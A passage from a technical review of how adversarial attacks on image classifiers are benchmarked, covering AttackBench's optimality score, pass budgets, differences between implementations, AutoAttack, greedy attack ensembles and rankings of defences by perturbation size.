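|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3 of 5 |
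| Attack B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Shorter of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4 of 5 |

Attack A has the better median distance, but attack B has the higher success rate at size 1. At size 0.4, A has the higher success rate, with two successes to B's none. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives this sensitivity to the chosen size as one reason results from different papers are hard to compare.

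Each measure gives one point on the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against perturbation size. The success rate is determined by the curve's height at one size, and the median is the size at which the curve falls to one half. A's distance on input 4 could be 16 instead of 1.6 without changing either number. Neither number measures how much an attack could have improved. On input 4, for example, A used 5 dB more power than B.

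### The optimality score

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to score attacks over the whole curve. For every input, they take the shortest distance that any of the tested attacks found, as in the last row of the table. The largest of these distances, ε₀, is the size at which the best curve reaches zero. In the example it is 2. The optimality score of attack a is

(ρ(0) · ε₀ − S_a) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − S_best),

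where ρ(0) is the model's accuracy without an attack and S is the area under a robustness curve between 0 and ε₀. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ(0) throughout, so its curve encloses a rectangle of area ρ(0) · ε₀. The score is the area that attack a removes from this rectangle, divided by the area that the best distances remove. (The published equation has ρ(ε₀) where ρ(0) should be, and the 2025 conference version repeats it. This must be a slip, since the text describes accuracy without an attack and Scionis and colleagues print ρ(0).)

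The model classifies an input correctly until the perturbation size reaches that input's distance, so the area is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The area is 0.94 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.80 for the best distances. A scores (2 − 0.94)/(2 − 0.80), or 88%, and B scores 85%.

The scale of the score depends on the hardest input. If we add a sixth input on which both attacks find a distance of 10, the scores rise to 98.5% and 97.6%, although neither attack has improved on the other five. Converting a score to decibels therefore also requires the ratio of ε₀ to the average best distance. If ε₀ is three times that average, a score of 92.9% means that the attack's average distance is about 14% too long, or 1.2 dB. If ε₀ is ten times the average, the same score means that the distance is 64% too long, or 4.3 dB.

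### One limit for 102 implementations

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation with its default settings. They describe testing all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks, which makes 650 experiments, but they report 815.

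AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward together, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an image has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the run, which corrects for programs that return only their last one.

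PGD and other fixed-budget attacks need a limit on perturbation size, so AttackBench runs them ten times per image with different limits and divides the passes among the runs. For the ℓ2 norm, the first limit is 1. AttackBench then halves the limit after each success or doubles it after each failure until one run has succeeded and another has failed, and it uses binary search for the remaining runs. If the smallest perturbation the attack can find has size 0.1, the first five runs narrow this to between 0.0625 and 0.125, and the other five locate it to within 0.002.

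The limit affects Carlini and Wagner's attack most. Most implementations use 10,000 steps for each value of c, but Cinà and colleagues ran the whole search within 2,000 passes. The resulting scores are therefore for a much shorter attack than the one Carlini and Wagner designed.

The table gives ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The means for the penalty attack, ALMA and FAB are calculated from the individual results. The five networks are one with no defence, one with a certified defence, one with adversarial training meant to generalise to unfamiliar attacks, one whose defence obscures its gradients, and one with adversarial training on augmented data.

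| Attack | Mean | Undefended | Certified | Generalising | Obscured gradients | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| APGD | 92.9 | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| PDGD | 91.7 | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| FMN | 90.8 | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, shortened | 81.8 | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
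| ALMA | 76.0 | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 |
| FAB | 75.4 | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 40.6 | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| One-step gradient method | 37.9 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 |

The first four attacks are too close to rank with confidence, and the choice of networks matters more than the differences between these attacks. FAB averages 94.0% on four of the networks but only 1.2% on the fifth, which has obscured gradients. FAB and DeepFool both use the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, and that estimate is probably poor on this network. ALMA is the strongest attack in the table on the undefended network and on the one trained with augmented data, but it ranks sixth by average.

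DeepFool also scores low because it stops as soon as the label changes. On the undefended network, the original code therefore used only 28 passes per image, and 67.2% is a respectable score for that number. A common limit caps the passes each attack can use, but an attack that stops early may still use far fewer than the others.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't set the step length, and that none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step length. These are correlations among attacks that differ in many other ways, but they agree with the earlier experiments on DDN and APGD.

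### The same attack in different software

Versions of the same attack can differ more than different attacks do. The next table gives the highest and lowest mean ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 for five attacks, again partly calculated from individual results. It leaves out versions that failed on more than a tenth of the images for any network. BIM is PGD without the random start, and AdvLib is a library by Rony and Ben Ayed, two members of the AttackBench team.

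| Attack | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9 (Foolbox) | 88.5 (AdvLib) |
| APGD | 92.9 (original code) | 71.5 (ART) |
| FMN | 90.8 (AdvLib) | 53.9 (Foolbox) |
| BIM | 88.3 (Foolbox) | 22.6 (ART) |
| PGD | 83.0 (TorchAttacks) | 54.7 (AdvLib) |

Some gaps have simple explanations. ART's APGD makes five random starts by default and the original makes one, so ART's version runs out of passes before trying the smaller budgets. For the ℓ1 norm, this reduced its score from 90.9% to about 26%. Some versions of FAB and the penalty attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. AdvLib also has a second version of DDN, labelled NQ, which scores 92.9%. NQ probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning this version doesn't round the image to whole brightness levels.

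APGD's ℓ2 score on ImageNet also differed widely between implementations, at 36.2% for the original code and 95.9% for AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 the original code with cross-entropy did slightly better than AdvLib's version.

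Other programs hardly ran. The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image. Foolbox's version scored 30.9% on average, but it made no backward passes on three of the five networks, so it never followed a gradient on those three. That result is not evidence against the method, which did well in Brendel and colleagues' tests.

A few of AttackBench's published entries can't be right. TorchAttacks' version of APGD reportedly used one forward pass and no backward passes on each network. It could therefore have succeeded only on images that the network already misclassified, so its score should be zero, but the tables list 56 to 71%. Several other programs with very low success rates also have surprisingly high scores. The leading attacks succeeded on almost every image, so the problem probably doesn't affect them, but the lower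 half of the ranking is less reliable.

### AutoAttack

No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. Researchers can reduce this problem by running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. The standard ensemble of this kind is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced with APGD. It consists of APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust at size ε only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses AutoAttack.

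AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and skips any image on which an earlier attack has already succeeded, so the number of passes it needs depends on the network. In ℓ2 tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used an average of 195 passes per image on a network with no robust accuracy and 7,566 on one with 77.1%. That is about 95 more passes for each percentage point of robust accuracy, which implies that an image that withstands all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 passes.

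AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which makes results from different papers comparable. But it tests one perturbation size at a time and doesn't return a minimum distance. A researcher also can't choose a faster, rougher evaluation or a slower, more thorough one.

### Dividing passes among attacks

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published *Adversarial Frontiers*, which replaces AutoAttack's fixed list of attacks with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, each ensemble limited to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. They chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on the other 13.

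For the ℓ2 norm, the pool contained ALMA, DDN, FMN, PDGD, PDPGD and APGDmin (their own minimum-norm version of APGD). APGDmin was run with each of two losses. Each attack had one ordinary run and nine runs aimed at the highest-scoring wrong classes, and all except ALMA and DDN also had five random restarts. Each run could use up to 1,000 passes. The pool had roughly 95 runs per image, so even the largest ensemble uses about an eighth of the passes needed to run the whole pool.

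A greedy algorithm divides the passes among the runs. Starting with none allocated, it compares every permitted increase in a run's share, in multiples of 100 passes, and chooses the one that raises the mean optimality score most per additional pass. For example, it chooses a gain of 0.4 points for 100 passes over a gain of one point for 500. It repeats this until no permitted increase fits the limit or improves the score. Allocations never shrink, so a user can begin with the 4,000-pass ensemble and extend the same runs later.

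Choosing attacks greedily can miss the best combination. In the invented example, suppose a third attack, C, finds distances 0.05 longer than the best on every input. Alone it scores 97%, more than A or B. If all three attacks need the same amount of computation and there is only enough for two, the greedy rule selects C and then A, for a joint score of 99%, although A and B together would score 100%.

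The example also shows why an attack that does well alone may add little to a group. DDN shared first place in AttackBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, but none of the ℓ2 ensembles includes it or FMN. In the 4,000-pass ensemble, ALMA gets 1,000 passes, PDGD gets 1,400 and APGDmin gets 1,600. The choice of networks may have helped ALMA, since it also beat DDN on AttackBench's network with augmented data.

### Results on 13 unseen networks

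Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the networks the algorithm hadn't used. The table gives mean optimality scores, with AutoAttack's means calculated from the individual results. The last two columns give the number of networks on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Matched or beaten, 4,000 | Matched or beaten, 12,000 |
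|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Max norm | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The only ℓ2 exception was a network trained to resist changes to a limited number of pixels, on which AutoAttack scored 99.99%.

The score favours the ensembles, though. The reference distances come from the same pool of attacks, so an ensemble must approach 100% as its limit grows, while AutoAttack may not. AutoAttack also gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes per network and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve falls below those lines, as it probably does for large perturbations, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

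Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual perturbation sizes avoids both problems because it depends only on the errors each method found. For the ℓ2 norm, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at every limit. With 12,000 passes, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did (about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet). On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. For the max norm, AutoAttack remained ahead by 0.2 points on average, and the largest ensemble matched or beat it on only five networks.

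The ensembles are therefore the better choice for measuring minimum power, at least on defended networks like these. AutoAttack can still need less computation at a single perturbation size, since it took only a few hundred passes per image on the least robust of the 13 networks.

The algorithm had not used the 13 networks before, but they were fairly similar to the 17 it had used. Several came from the same research teams, including pairs from the same paper that were split between the two groups. This may partly explain why mean scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points.

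### When robustness curves cross

The same measurements can rank defences, but the ranking can depend on the perturbation size. Suppose every input to network P has a minimum distance of 1, while for network Q half the inputs have a minimum distance of 0.4 and half have a minimum distance of 3. As the size increases from 0.5 to 2, P's robust accuracy falls from 100% to zero, while Q's stays at 50%. The curves cross at size 1, so a comparison at any single size would miss the change in ranking.

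Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by robustness can change with perturbation size. At the customary ℓ2 size of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against the max norm had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against the ℓ1, ℓ2 and max norms together. For larger perturbations, the second network was more robust. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in the max-norm ranking as the perturbation size changed. Some of this movement may be noise, because a few images out of 1,000 can swap two networks with similar robust accuracy.

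Scionis and colleagues define the Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a perturbation size. They take the largest distance that any network achieves on each image and draw the robustness curve for these distances. A network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this one. The area under a network's curve is its average distance, with images it misclassifies from the start counted as zero, and the denominator is the same for every network, so the index ranks networks by average distance. Adding a network to the comparison can change the scores but not the order of the existing networks.

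Average distance gives large perturbations as much weight as small ones. Q's average is 1.7 and P's is 1, so Q ranks higher even though half its inputs fail at 0.4. Of the two real networks, the one trained against three norms has an index of 60.4% and the other 59.5%, which reverses their ranking at size 0.5, where the gap is 11 points. A defender who cares only about small perturbations should use the part of the curve that covers them.

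The norm matters even more than the size. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first for the max norm was 16th of 20 for ℓ2, and the top network for ℓ2 was 12th for the max norm. The top five for ℓ2 had all been trained against ℓ2 or ℓ1 perturbations. A high max-norm ranking is therefore weak evidence that a network can withstand minimum-power attacks.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save passes when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, a researcher can reject the new network, because further attacks can only lower its curve. This is sound as long as the established curve is accurate, but both curves are upper limits on robustness, so a stronger attack could lower the established one and reverse their order.

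### What the best of a pool leaves out

Both studies score each attack against the best result in a pool of attacks, which may not be the true minimum. In the one-entry example, gradient descent crosses the boundary at 3 although the nearest crossing is at −1. If every attack in the pool went to 3, they would all get perfect scores. Adding an attack to the pool can also lower the scores of the others. If a new attack reduced the best distance on input 4 of the invented table from 0.9 to 0.5, A's score would drop from 88% to 83% although its perturbations had not changed.

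Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give a direct example of an attack missing adversarial perturbations within its limit. With an ℓ1 limit of 20, APGD fooled an ImageNet vision transformer on 63.5% of the images. When they also limited the change to each pixel value to 4/255, the success rate rose to 67.25%. Every perturbation allowed in the second run was also allowed in the first, so the first run must have missed some that fool the network. The added limit changed the path of the search, and the two runs also used different code to enforce their limits.

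The people who choose the pool of attacks also have a stake in it, since members of the AttackBench team designed DDN, ALMA and FMN, and Scionis and colleagues designed APGDmin. APGDmin takes 40% of the passes in Scionis and colleagues' smallest ℓ2 ensemble, and they don't report how their ensembles perform without it. Outside submissions would help, and AttackBench accepts them without rerunning the older attacks, but in September 2025 the project page by Cinà, Rony and Pintor still described the original 102 implementations.

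Neither pool includes gradient-free attacks, so these studies don't show how such attacks compare with gradient search when both use the same amount of computation. AutoAttack does include Square Attack, which is gradient-free, but the results don't separate its contribution from those of the other three attacks. A benchmark that included gradient-free attacks would also need to measure computation in a unit other than passes, because a backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. With 2,000 passes, PGD can take 1,000 steps, each using one forward and one backward pass, while Square Attack can test 2,000 candidates using only forward passes. PGD would therefore use about 50% more computation.
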